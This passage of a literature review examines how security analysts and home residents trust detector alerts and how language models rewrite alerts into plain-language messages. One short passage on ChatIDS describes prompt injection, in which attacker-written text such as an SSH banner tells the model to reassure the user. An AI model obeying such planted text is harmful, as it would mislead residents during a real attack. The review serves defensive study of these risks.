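Chance could explain the differences in the first and third rows, but probably not those in the other two. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, about 26 of 56 analysts with the agent missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 without. The first and third rows support Bono's claim that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, but analysts did rely heavily on its harmless verdicts.

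At these rates, analysts without the agent would classify about 17 of the 25 emails correctly, and analysts with it about 21. The agent alone would classify 23 correctly. Both groups of analysts would find about 4.1 of the 5 malicious emails. The agent therefore helped almost entirely by reducing false alarms, since it led analysts to miss about as many malicious emails as it helped them catch.

These figures measure the combined effect of verdicts and reasons, not the effect of the reasons alone. They do show that many professionals did not become suspicious of a wrong verdict when it came with a plausible reason, even though they could check that reason against screenshots, full message text and lists of links.

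Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Under this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many in a scenario with more malicious emails and a less accurate agent. In both scenarios, 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and reasons combined. But 54% of analysts caught the planted malicious email among those the agent had cleared, which they could not have done if those emails had been hidden.

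### More false alarms, slower decisions

Trust also depends on how often the detector is wrong. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington asked 52 volunteers to play junior analysts. Most came from computing courses and mailing lists, though the researchers also invited the university's IT security staff. They discarded one person's data.

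The alerts concerned "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Innocent causes include a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on judging each alert. Of the 50 alerts given to each group, 25 (50%) were false for one group and 43 (86%) for the other. These percentages are shares of alerts, not false positive rates.

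| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes to judge all alerts | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The drop from 80% to 33% mostly reflects the larger number of false alarms shown to the second group, though the researchers suggest that people who saw few real attacks may not have learned to recognise them. On average, the first group escalated 78% of the real attacks and, by calculation from the published scores, about 28% of the false alarms. If they had escalated the second group's 7 real and 43 false alerts at the same rates, only about 31% of their escalations would have been real attacks. The second group was no worse at recognising false alarms.

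Unreliability slowed people down. The second group spent about 21 seconds on each alert and the first group about 16. Nobody told either group how reliable the detector was. One participant in the second group said they had escalated many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. Both groups had the playbook, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they have nothing to check an alert against.

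### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, observed a working team rather than running an experiment, where participants look at whatever researchers show them. The team of 11 analysts already used a model that classified files, such as PDFs, as malicious or benign. The researchers added TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to display the ten features that most influenced each verdict. Red bars marked features that pointed towards malicious, and green bars marked those that pointed towards benign.

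The researchers recorded clicks and cursor movements for 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. The model triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events that deserved further work. They opened the existing, plainer explanation for 2 of the 9 events before the change, and the new one for 2 of the 8 after it. The researchers sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust, and one filled it in.

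Some of the reasons were practical. The tool sat inside a collapsed menu in a separate program, and not everyone attended the training day. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues think the main reason was that checking the model was not part of the analysts' job. The model was one of several detection mechanisms, which often contradicted one another, and working out how one of them had reached its result was seldom the quickest way to decide. The analysts could look at the suspicious file itself. They also seemed to trust the model already, so they had little need for a tool meant to overcome scepticism.

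Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but the evidence for that is thin. Their logs show whether analysts agreed with the model, which they did in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict, but not whether either was right. Analysts also opened only two explanations, too few to reveal an improvement. The pilot is good evidence that busy professionals will ignore an explanation they don't need, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they read one.

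The researchers then interviewed three people who maintain the model. These maintainers had more use for explanations, because their work includes finding wrong predictions and deciding which files to add to the training data. All three wanted a measure of the model's confidence and found its output hard to judge without one. They also pointed out that the ten features shown are a small part of the total, so their bars can suggest the opposite verdict from the model's.

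### What analysts say about explanations

Interviews have given more favourable results. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed two kinds of alert about network scanning to ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a machine sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown first without an explanation, then with the three most important features according to LIME and SHAP.

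The participants found the rule-based alert easy to understand. They thought the neural network's alert gave a better overview of the data, but that it required more knowledge and explained too little for them to make a decision. They did not expect either kind of alert to save time overall. Many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, which surprised the researchers, who had meant to hide such details. One participant was enthusiastic because SHAP and LIME pointed to features "I never would have thought of checking".

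That enthusiasm may have been misplaced. SHAP's second most important feature was a time-to-live of 254. The network was trained on UNSW-NB15, and Shreekumar and colleagues attributed a similar pattern in an extended version of that data to the dataset itself. The third feature, a TCP window size of 0, was probably just a filler value, because the top feature was a protocol value for packets that carry nothing after their IPv6 header, and so there was no TCP connection. An analyst who checked such features first, as this one proposed to, could waste time on quirks of laboratory data. The interviews could not reveal this problem, because nobody had to use the explanation and find out whether it was right.

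Durojaye and Naiseh, in *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked nine experts (academics, machine-learning engineers and contributors to technical websites) to rate a detector built from decision trees, with explanations from LIME. Six said they trusted the model based on its explanations, five thought they might use it in making decisions, and three said the explanations lacked the detail they needed. Even if the nine were a random sample of experts, the true share who would trust the model could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 88%.

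One questionnaire item reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and slightly over half of the experts considered the model reliable on this item. The detector was wrong about 1% of the time even on its own test data, so an expert who fully agreed with the statement would be overtrusting it, yet the evaluation counts agreement as success.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of opinions for *Too Much to Trust*, surveying 248 people who work in security operations and interviewing 24. Analysts wanted the concrete signs of an attack, such as a known malicious address, followed by what to do next. Few mentioned using detailed feature scores during live work. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations". A manager wanted to know where a confidence figure came from, and another participant complained that a popular tool had no information about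 the organisation it was protecting.

Participants also said they would accept explained output from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a sign of how much analysts value explanation, but it also suggests that a vendor could win acceptance by making the explanations more convincing without improving the detector. Analysts might act differently with a real queue of alerts than they said they would.

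Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a point, then falls as detail becomes a burden. They coded interview statements for trust and complexity and averaged the results, so the curve is a reasonable hypothesis about analysts but doesn't measure their decisions.

Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 professionals and found that explanations had shifted their work to reading and verifying confidence scores, feature scores and records of where the data came from. The researchers call this burden explanation load. Trust went through cycles of deference and scepticism. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, confidence tended to rise after visible successes and fall after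 errors or well-publicised failures. Analysts also considered how an override would look if somebody later scrutinised it, so their response to the advice did not reflect trust alone.

In *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems*, Soroko, Savino and colleagues (2023) gave 12 system administrators a mock-up of an AI firewall that also showed how colleagues had responded to its earlier advice. The administrators were sceptical of AI in general and thought a system had to earn trust. They found colleagues' experience useful only if it came with enough context and met their own standards of quality.

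### How good ratings and null results fit together

The interviews and the experiments measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Six of nine experts said that an explanation made them trust a detector, while a comparison of 139 people found no improvement in decisions with explanations. An explanation can be interesting, reassuring or educational without changing which domains a person blocks. Eriksson and Grov's participants welcomed the new information but doubted that it was enough to act on.

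Small evaluations are also set up in a way that favours good ratings. Durojaye and Naiseh had no second group that saw the detector without explanations, so their experts' trust may have come more from its 99% accuracy than from anything LIME showed. People who agree to evaluate a new tool may be more curious about it than colleagues who decline, and the analysts in the pilot, who had not volunteered, mostly left the tool closed. Participants also risk nothing by rating a bad explanation highly, while an analyst who relies on one at work may have to answer for a missed attack.

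Interviews are still the better way to find out what an explanation should contain. Researchers would probably not have learned from a trust score that analysts want to be told the next step before the reasons. But interviews cannot show that an explanation with the right content would lead to better decisions. The experiment by Roch and colleagues tested particular explanations of one kind of decision, so better explanations might produce better results.

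Loose use of the word "calibration" adds to the confusion. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four styles of explanation for analysts and measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire score from 0 to 100. A score of 80 may be well calibrated for one detector and far too high for another. The researchers also counted decision reversals, where someone changed an initial judgement after reading the explanation. This count is closer to a measure of reliance, but it treats a change from a right answer to a wrong one the same as the opposite, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

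### What carries over to a home

Professionals can check an alert against other evidence. The analysts in the pilot, for example, did not need an explanation because they had the file. Residents mostly have no other evidence, so when they doubt an alert about a doorbell, the explanation may be all they have to go on. An explanation could therefore matter more in a home than in any of these studies, and do more harm when it is wrong. Almost half of the analysts using Microsoft's agent accepted a plausible reason for clearing a malicious email, although they could inspect the email. There is little reason to expect residents to do better with a network flow they cannot see.

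Research on alarms in other fields suggests that residents may instead obey every alarm or ignore them all. The 2023 false-alarm paper cites laboratory experiments in which operators tended towards one of these extremes when they lacked the information to confirm an alarm. The quality of the explanation would not matter to residents who did either.

Residents do have one advantage, because they already know the local context in their homes. The same paper cites an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions about alerts more than general security expertise did. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted tools that supplied this sort of context.

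Analysts adjust their trust as they see a detector succeed or fail, but households seldom see those outcomes. Reports of what happened after similar alerts in other homes might partly replace that experience, much as the administrators in Soroko and colleagues' study learned from their coworkers. A count of how many people dismissed the alert would be a poor substitute, because those people may have been guessing too.

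Professionals and residents also differ in what a mistake costs them, which affects how much reliance is right. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of ignoring a real attack and *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of acting on a false alarm. Ignoring the alert costs *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. Acting is the cheaper choice when

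p ≥ C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as acting on a false alarm, an alert is worth acting on when the chance that it is real exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A resident who thinks an alert is probably false may therefore still be right to unplug the doorbell for an evening. For a heating system in winter, where a needless shutdown might do as much harm as the attack, the threshold would be 50%. Someone who treats the two alerts differently may trust the detector equally, which is another reason not to infer trust from how many alerts people obey.

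Chowdhury and Tanvir also simulated analysts who see a confidence score that does not reflect these costs, and found that they miss more attacks. They assumed that such analysts escalate only at a score of 0.7 or higher, instead of 0.5, and a higher threshold can't produce fewer misses. The simulation did not test whether real people respond to a displayed score this way. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, people worked through simulated alerts with an AI tool, and the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts were enough to push them towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

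A home detector already works the way Bono recommends for analysts, since the resident sees only what it flags. A home has no equivalent of the planted emails that 54% of analysts rescued.

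## Rewriting alerts in plain language with language models

A resident who doesn't understand "SURICATA SSH too long banner" or a table of SHAP scores could still understand a paragraph of ordinary English. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write one in seconds, so researchers have begun using them to turn a detector's output into messages for residents. A message can translate the alert's name, explain why this detector raised the alert, or tell the resident what to do. Each of these requires different information, and a language model can write fluently about all three even when it has the information for only one.

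### From alert to message

Most of these systems work in roughly the same way.

1. The detector raises an alert. A rule-based detector supplies the name of the rule, and a neural detector supplies a score and perhaps a type of attack.
2. The software adds context, such as the device, the flow record or the reputation of the address at the other end. Some systems also add SHAP or LIME scores. The one in *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025), for example, adds tables from both methods to explain a neural detector for mobile networks.
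3. The software puts all of this into a prompt, a set of written instructions that also describe the reader and the kind of message wanted.
4. The language model writes the message, and an app shows it to the resident.

The language model is not given the detector's weights, so any reason the message attributes to the detector must come from the context in step 2 or from general information about attacks in the language model's training.

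### ChatIDS, a system for households

*ChatIDS* (Jüttner, Grimmer and Buchmann, 2023) proposed a system of this kind for homes. It takes alerts from rule-based detectors such as Snort and Suricata, because the alert names are specific enough for a language model to work with, so it does not explain a neural network. It used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. Its design is still commonly cited, and *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, cites it as a way to help non-expert users.

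In the extended version of their paper, Jüttner and colleagues give the example of the alert "SURICATA SSH too long banner" on a Philips Hue Bridge. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a machine remotely, and the banner is a line of text in which each side identifies its software. An overlong banner may be an attempt to exploit a flaw or the result of a badly written program.

The rewritten message tells "Jon" that somebody is trying to get into the bridge without authorisation, like "someone trying to open a window to your house", although the alert did not establish this. It warns that the intruder could change the lights or reach personal data, and advises Jon to update the bridge, change his password, remove devices he does not recognise and watch for lights that switch on by themselves. The advice is reasonable, and most of it would do no harm after a false alarm.

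This kind of overstatement is likely because the prompt states that the detector "has detected an intrusion" and requests a message that will motivate the user to stop it. ChatIDS also stores each explanation and reuses it when the same alert recurs, so a real attack and a false alarm that trigger the same rule would produce the same text.

### What the ChatIDS evaluation measured

Jüttner and colleagues wanted residents to be able to judge how likely an alert is to be false, how urgent it is and what to do about it. They tested the first version on 8 alerts and judged every explanation correct. They tested the extended version on 20 alerts and scored each message themselves on a scale from −2 to 2. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

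| What the researchers scored | Average |
|---|---|
| Accurate description, plain wording | 1.1 |
| Consequences, sense of urgency | 1.6 |
| Countermeasures (clear enough to follow, and sufficient) | −0.1 |

The messages conveyed urgency much better than they explained what to do. Jüttner and colleagues found many countermeasures too general to follow without further help, and concluded that the countermeasures would not fully remove the threat.

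The first row was meant to cover whether residents could recognise a false alarm. An accurate description in plain words does not give them that ability, and the researchers treated all 20 alerts as requiring action. The message about the SSH banner got full marks for description, wording, consequences and urgency, but no residents took part. In a later study, Jüttner and colleagues tested the length and complexity of such notifications on 130 people.

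The table below compares what a message would need for each of its possible purposes with what ChatIDS supplied.

| Purpose | Information needed | What ChatIDS supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the alert's name | General knowledge of attacks | The name, which is usually enough |
| Explain why the detector raised the alert | The rule's condition and the values that met it or, for a neural detector, a faithful explanation | Neither |
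| Say what to do | The device, its settings and what the residents were doing | At most the device |

### The trust and privacy problems it left open

Experts in security, law, ethics and privacy listed problems for Jüttner and colleagues to solve but did not score the messages. Some residents might fear a persuasive machine that works against their interests. Others might trust it too much and act on false alerts. The ethicists asked how drastic a message may be when it is meant to make somebody act, since a convincing message about a false alarm can cause harm. It is also unclear who would be liable if a poor explanation let an attack succeed.

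ChatIDS sends alerts to another company's language model, which reveals to that company that a home may be under attack. To limit this, ChatIDS removes device and network identifiers and hides the real alert among dummy ones. The experts thought the recipient could still draw some conclusions about which devices a home has. But without the device's name, the language model can't tailor its instructions to the device. The published message to Jon mentions the bridge and its app because the researchers printed a version that was not anonymised. They acknowledge that anonymisation could remove relevant context.

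A vendor could avoid sending data out of the home by running a small language model there, but small models tend to make more mistakes. An alert can also contain text that an attacker wrote, such as an SSH banner, which the machine at the other end chooses. If the software copied the banner into the prompt, the attacker could try to include instructions such as "tell the user that everything is fine".

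### Reasons from a model that cannot see the detector

A neural detector has no rule name to translate. In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 or Llama 3 the flow record, told it that a detector had flagged the flow as malicious, and asked why.

GPT-4 listed eight suspicious signs for one flow. One was that the record contained the SYN, ACK and FIN flags, which GPT-4 interpreted as a single abnormal packet. But the record combines the flags of every packet in the conversation, and any TCP connection that opens and closes normally includes all three. Another sign was port 80, the standard port for web traffic.

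Two experts checked the explanations of 50 attack flows and counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was valid. GPT-4's explanations were correct for 40% of the flows and Llama 3's for 26%. Houssel and colleagues then gave the models definitions of the fields, the location and reputation of the addresses, and earlier connections between the same machines. With this context, GPT-4 reached 80%, but Llama 3 only 36%. The new explanation of the example flow mentioned that the source address was known for password guessing, which a resident could understand, but it still called the combination of flags unusual.

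These scores do not measure faithfulness, because the flows came from a labelled dataset and there was no detector whose reasoning the explanations could match. The test also included no harmless flows. A prompt that asks why a flow is malicious would probably produce an equally long list of reasons for a false alarm. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) supports this concern. The language models it tested explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity, apparently because of unusual names and high volumes.

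In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the features that most influenced actual detectors. They trained a random forest on each of three public intrusion datasets and used SHAP and LIME to find its three most influential features. They then asked GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that can run locally, to name the most influential features. The prompts described the detector and its features and included 50 rows of data and 50 predictions, but no SHAP or LIME scores.

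The table shows the share of each model's top three features that matched the SHAP and LIME features. The last column gives the calculated score for random guessing.

| Dataset | Features | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.67 across the datasets and their classes, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.33. On the first dataset, both overrated the "user agent", the text a program sends to identify itself to a server, although SHAP gave it almost no importance. Freitas and colleagues attribute this to semantic bias, a tendency to choose features whose meaning makes them seem relevant. An expert could make the same mistake, so such an explanation would look plausible. The detectors were not neural networks, but the language models had no access to their internals, so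 there is little reason to expect better results with a neural detector.

### What SHAP and LIME scores change

When the prompt contains SHAP or LIME scores, the language model can report which features mattered instead of guessing. Freitas and colleagues report that this substantially improved faithfulness, though they give no agreement score. They then showed explanations to 38 people, most with basic or intermediate knowledge of security. Twenty-two preferred GPT-5's text based on SHAP and LIME, 13 preferred GPT-OSS-20B's, and 3 preferred the plots alone. Only 15 considered GPT-5's text suitable for non-technical readers. Participants did not have to find an error or decide about an alert, so the results show only which format they preferred.

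An earlier system, *HuntGPT* (Ali and Kostakos, 2023), combined a random forest, SHAP, LIME and GPT-3.5 in a dashboard with a chatbot. Ali and Kostakos tested GPT-3.5 on questions from security certification exams and found that it got 72% to 82.5% right. They also measured the readability of its answers and found that they required a college or graduate reading level. Neither test compared the chatbot's explanations with the detector.

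Language models still make errors when the scores are in the prompt. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured these errors for decisions about credit, jobs and education. Five language models received the three features with the largest SHAP values and wrote explanations for 400 people who had been turned down or marked as at risk. The table shows how often the explanations correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect and the order of importance.

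| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mistral Large | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 71% | 73% |
| Ministral 14B | 93% | 76% | 73% |

Wrong directions are the most serious of these errors for a resident, and 86% of them presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. When all three top features pointed towards passing, as they did for a third of the students, two of the models made up a problem, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

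When Ramkumar and colleagues explained a correct alert about a flood attack on an Echo Dot, most of the top features pointed towards normal traffic. A weak language model rewriting that explanation might well present those features as evidence of an attack. The resident would then get a more consistent account than the detector's scores support, with no sign that the explanation was wrong.

Better models reduce the problem, and a vendor that wants to keep data in the home may be able to improve small ones. Padín-Torrente, Carneiro-Diaz and Ortega-Fernandez explained a neural detector's alerts with SHAP and local language models, and found that expert-validated knowledge brought the small models closer to the large ones. However, they evaluated the results with another language model rather than with people.

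A program can also catch many errors before a message goes out. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the order, direction and value of each feature from the text, and a program compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. This check can't catch errors in the SHAP scores or statements that go beyond the table.

Such statements are common when the prompt asks for a story. Machado, Scherer and colleagues (2026) gave the same SHAP plots to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini in *Natural Language-Based Explainable Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*. For one Wi-Fi attack, ChatGPT and DeepSeek described the attacker as camouflaging the traffic, while Gemini described the changes as easy to detect. The models also stressed features that SHAP had not ranked highly. Machado and colleagues regard the different answers as complementary,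 but a SHAP plot contains no information about an attacker's intentions, and a resident would see only one answer.

Accurate texts can mislead too. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026, *Quality Without Usefulness*) had language models turn SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use into text. They then asked language-model judges, standing in for human readers, whether each forecast was reliable. When the researchers corrupted the input data, the judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without the text and 15% with it. Because the text described the SHAP scores faithfully, it made forecasts based on bad data look sensible. In another experiment, a text about a different forecast raised the judges' confidence almost as much as the right one, though both increases were small. People may react differently, so these effects still need testing with residents.

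### A false alarm turned into an instruction

Suppose that a home's internet connection fails one evening and the doorbell keeps trying to reach its maker's server. The neural detector sees a long flow with many connection requests and gives it an attack score of 0.90. SHAP attributes 0.45 of the score to the duration and 0.35 to the requests. A prompt like that of ChatIDS then tells the language model that the detector has found an intrusion. The resident might read:

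> Someone has taken over your doorbell and is using it to attack other computers. Disconnect it now, reset it to factory settings and change your password.

The SHAP scores may be perfectly faithful, and the language model may have restated them correctly in its intermediate reasoning, but the message is still wrong because its certainty came from the prompt. The resident resets the doorbell and spends an hour setting it up again. By then the connection is back and the alerts have stopped, so the reset seems to have worked.

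A better message would keep the detector's observation separate from its interpretation:

> Your doorbell sent an unusually large number of connection requests this evening. This can mean that someone has taken it over, but it also happens when the internet connection fails. About 1 in 11 alerts like this one turn out to be real attacks. If your internet went down, you can probably ignore this. If not, unplug the doorbell tonight and check for an update tomorrow.

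The 1 in 11 figure is the illustrative share of true alerts calculated earlier. Until the vendor measures the real share, the message should say that nobody knows how often such alerts are right. It should not present the score of 0.90 as a 90% chance of an attack.

The language model should not supply the figure either; an app can insert a measured one. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which alerts a security analyst needed to see. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual input before the explanation, where fluent text is less likely to obscure it.

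The less certain the alert, the milder its advice should be. Even at 1 in 11, unplugging the doorbell for an evening can be worthwhile, because it causes little inconvenience. A factory reset is more disruptive, so it should wait until the resident has ruled out the outage or somebody has checked the device.

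## Experiments with non-expert users

In the language-model studies, researchers, security experts or other language models judged most of the messages. A few experiments have instead shown security messages to ordinary people, to test how a message should sound, whether a reason changes people's minds, and what people say they want from a warning. None explained a neural detector's alert to a resident, so they are better evidence of how people respond to messages than of whether people can judge a detector.

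### Sixty messages rated by 130 people

Jüttner and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to find out how long and how technical a notification should be. They chose ten Snort rules and ten common devices, including a speaker, a doorbell, a door lock, a light bulb and a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 60 messages, each about one rule and one device. The messages came in three levels of complexity (beginner, intermediate and expert) and two lengths. Short messages had two steps and about 100 words, and long ones had four steps and about 160.

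The expertise level in the prompt changed the advice as well as the vocabulary. The beginner prompt described a user who can switch a device off or ask for help but cannot change a password or install an update. For an Amazon Echo Dot speaker, the short beginner message advised unplugging it and contacting a friend or technician. The intermediate message advised restarting and updating the speaker, then changing the Wi-Fi password. The expert message recommended inspecting the speaker's traffic with monitoring tools and setting up WPA3, a Wi-Fi encryption standard.

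The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 85% lived in the UK. Each saw 30 messages, five of each kind, and rated every message from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how understandable it was, and how likely they would be to act on it. The table shows the averages.

| Level of the message | Liking | Understanding | Motivation to act |
|---|---|---|---|
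| Beginner | 2.96 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Intermediate | 3.77 | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| Expert | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.81 |

Intermediate messages scored highest on all three questions. The differences were modest, between about 0.4 and 0.9 points, but consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Even so, participants were lukewarm, and no level reached the scale's midpoint of 4 for liking.

The effect of a message's length depended on its level. Participants liked long beginner messages better than short ones (3.24 against 2.68) and were more willing to act on them (3.82 against 3.41). Expert messages were easier to understand when short (3.82 against 3.37). Short expert messages also scored slightly higher on the other two questions, but those differences could be due to chance.

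Surprisingly, participants found the beginner messages harder to understand than the intermediate ones, although the beginner messages used simpler language. Jüttner and colleagues acknowledge that some beginner messages contained awkward or generic phrases, such as advice to consult a professional cybersecurity expert. The prompt also required every short beginner message to use one of its two steps to recommend getting help. Someone who can install an update may well rate such a message poorly because it offers so little to do. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants preferred the intermediate wording or more useful advice.

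Jüttner and colleagues write that intermediate messages did best regardless of participants' skill, but they report no statistical test of this. Only about 14 participants rated their technical skill below neutral, and none rated it "very low", while about two thirds rated it above neutral. If all 14 had rated the beginner messages a full point higher, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.1. The researchers suspect that the study's title, which mentioned cybersecurity, attracted technically confident people. Their advice to use intermediate messages when a user's skill is unknown may therefore suit the average Prolific participant better than the residents who most need help.

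### Instructions without reasons

The published example messages name the device, mention "a possible security problem" and then give instructions. One briefly mentions a network scan, and the others do not describe what happened. Yet Jüttner and colleagues define an actionable notification partly as one that helps users tell real threats from false positives. The example messages do not help with this, and the researchers did not ask participants to make the distinction.

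The participants could not have done so anyway, because every message was hypothetical. They did not own the speaker, had not noticed it behaving strangely and, unlike a real resident, could not look at it.

A higher motivation to act is therefore not always an improvement. Like the ChatIDS prompt, these prompts described alerts to GPT-4o as detected intrusions, even the ambiguous alert about an unreachable port. The intermediate message included advice to change the Wi-Fi password, which disconnects every device in the house until somebody reconnects it. A resident who followed that advice after a false alarm would have to reconnect the devices needlessly.

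The experiment also had no control group that saw the original Snort alerts. Jüttner and colleagues recommend replacing raw alerts with messages written by language models. Such messages are very probably easier to understand than "PROTOCOL-ICMP Nemesis v1.1 Echo", but the study didn't measure how much easier. It also didn't test a cheaper alternative, in which an expert writes one plain sentence for each rule.

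Snort is a rule-based detector, so the results do not directly concern neural networks, but similar messages could easily accompany a neural detector's alerts. Jüttner and colleagues say that a language model needs only the device type and attack type to write a useful notification, and many neural detectors supply the attack type. The resident would then get a fluent message that did not show whether a readable rule or an opaque network had triggered it.

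The participants also rated how trustworthy each message was. Jüttner and colleagues found no significant effect and left the ratings out of the paper for brevity. This is a pity, because designers usually hope to gain trust, and without the averages we can't tell whether it was high or low. The study detected no difference in trust between levels or lengths, but with 130 participants it could have missed a small one. Taken at face value, the result suggests that wording can make people more willing to act without making them trust the message more. That would fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, though the participants only stated an intention to act, which is not yet reliance.

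### Warnings that give a reason

*Securing the smart home environment* (Martone, Cena and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study at the University of Turin, compared warnings with and without a reason. It looked at the rules that residents write to automate their homes, such as "if the last family member leaves home, then turn off lights", some of which make a burglary or a privacy breach easier. Sixteen people used a simulated app to decide whether to apply six rules, and the app warned them about the risky ones. One group saw only a label, such as "Physical damage", while the other also saw a sentence in everyday language about what could go wrong.

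Participants rated the explained warnings 4.9 out of 5 for being understandable and the bare labels 2.9. The explained warnings also scored higher for usefulness (4.75 against 4) and level of detail (4.5 against 3.25). The two groups rated persuasiveness similarly. Six people in the explanation group and four in the label group changed their minds about at least one rule.

The clearest difference between the groups concerned the rule about the lights, which everyone had judged harmless. After reading that dark windows would reveal to an attacker that the house was empty, five people in the explanation group dropped the rule, compared with one in the label group. With eight people in each group, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time for a single rule, and this was the most striking of six. Martone and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants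 for statistically significant results.

It is unclear whether those five people made the right choice. A house goes dark when its last occupant leaves, whether an app or a person turns off the lights, so dropping the rule protects the house only if the residents then leave a light on. The warning gave a plausible reason, people accepted it, and the researchers counted this as a success. They did not include any bad warnings, so the experiment does not show whether the explanation group would have rejected one.

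The Turin explanations also describe a danger rather than a detector. Residents can think through this danger because they know what an empty house looks like from the street. An explanation of a neural detector's alert would have to describe traffic measurements that residents have never seen.

Haesen (2025) tested that sort of explanation and got the opposite result in *Explaining trust and acceptance of AI in digital security*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku and Tilburg University. Haesen surveyed 52 people, recruited mostly through social media, who read about an office worker whose anti-phishing tool warns him about an email supposedly from LinkedIn. Both versions of the warning advised him to delete the email. One also gave the sender, subject and date, and a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's prediction changes as one feature varies.

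Trust in the tool averaged 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7 among the 24 people who saw the explanation and 4.91 among the 28 who did not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, and the true gap could plausibly be between almost nothing and nearly a full point. People who saw the explanation also found the tool slightly harder to use (4.57 against 5.06), though this difference may be due to chance. Overall acceptance of the tool was about the same in both groups. One passage of the thesis reverses the trust result, but its table and discussion both show lower trust among people who saw the explanation.

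Contrary to Haesen's expectations, explanations did not increase trust or strengthen the link between trusting the tool and accepting it. People who trusted the tool more were also more willing to accept it, to about the same degree in both groups.

Something other than the explanation itself may have caused the difference. Most respondents were Dutch, and many said the English survey was hard to follow. Another 77 people began the survey but didn't finish it, and if the graph drove some of them away, the two groups were no longer comparable. The explained version also called the email a "potential" phishing attempt, which may have sounded less sure. A single warning about a fictional email doesn't show how reliable the tool is, so neither 4.41 nor 4.91 can count as the right level of trust. The thesis is student work with a small sample, so it is a reason to doubt that explanations always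 raise trust, but not good evidence that they generally lower it. Its result resembles that of Roch and colleagues, whose more knowledgeable participants trusted an explained system less.

The wording of an explanation may matter as much as its presence. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) tested explanations from a smart home that guesses what its occupant is doing. Participants had more confidence in the system when they saw explanations from SHAP or from Anchors, a related method that gives its reasons as rules. The LIME-based explanations, which the researchers describe as poorly worded, could make people think the system was working badly. Every guess the participants saw was correct, though they did not know this, so the experiment shows that wording can raise or lower confidence while accuracy stays the same. It could not show whether a well-worded explanation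 would also raise confidence in a wrong guess.

### What home users say they want

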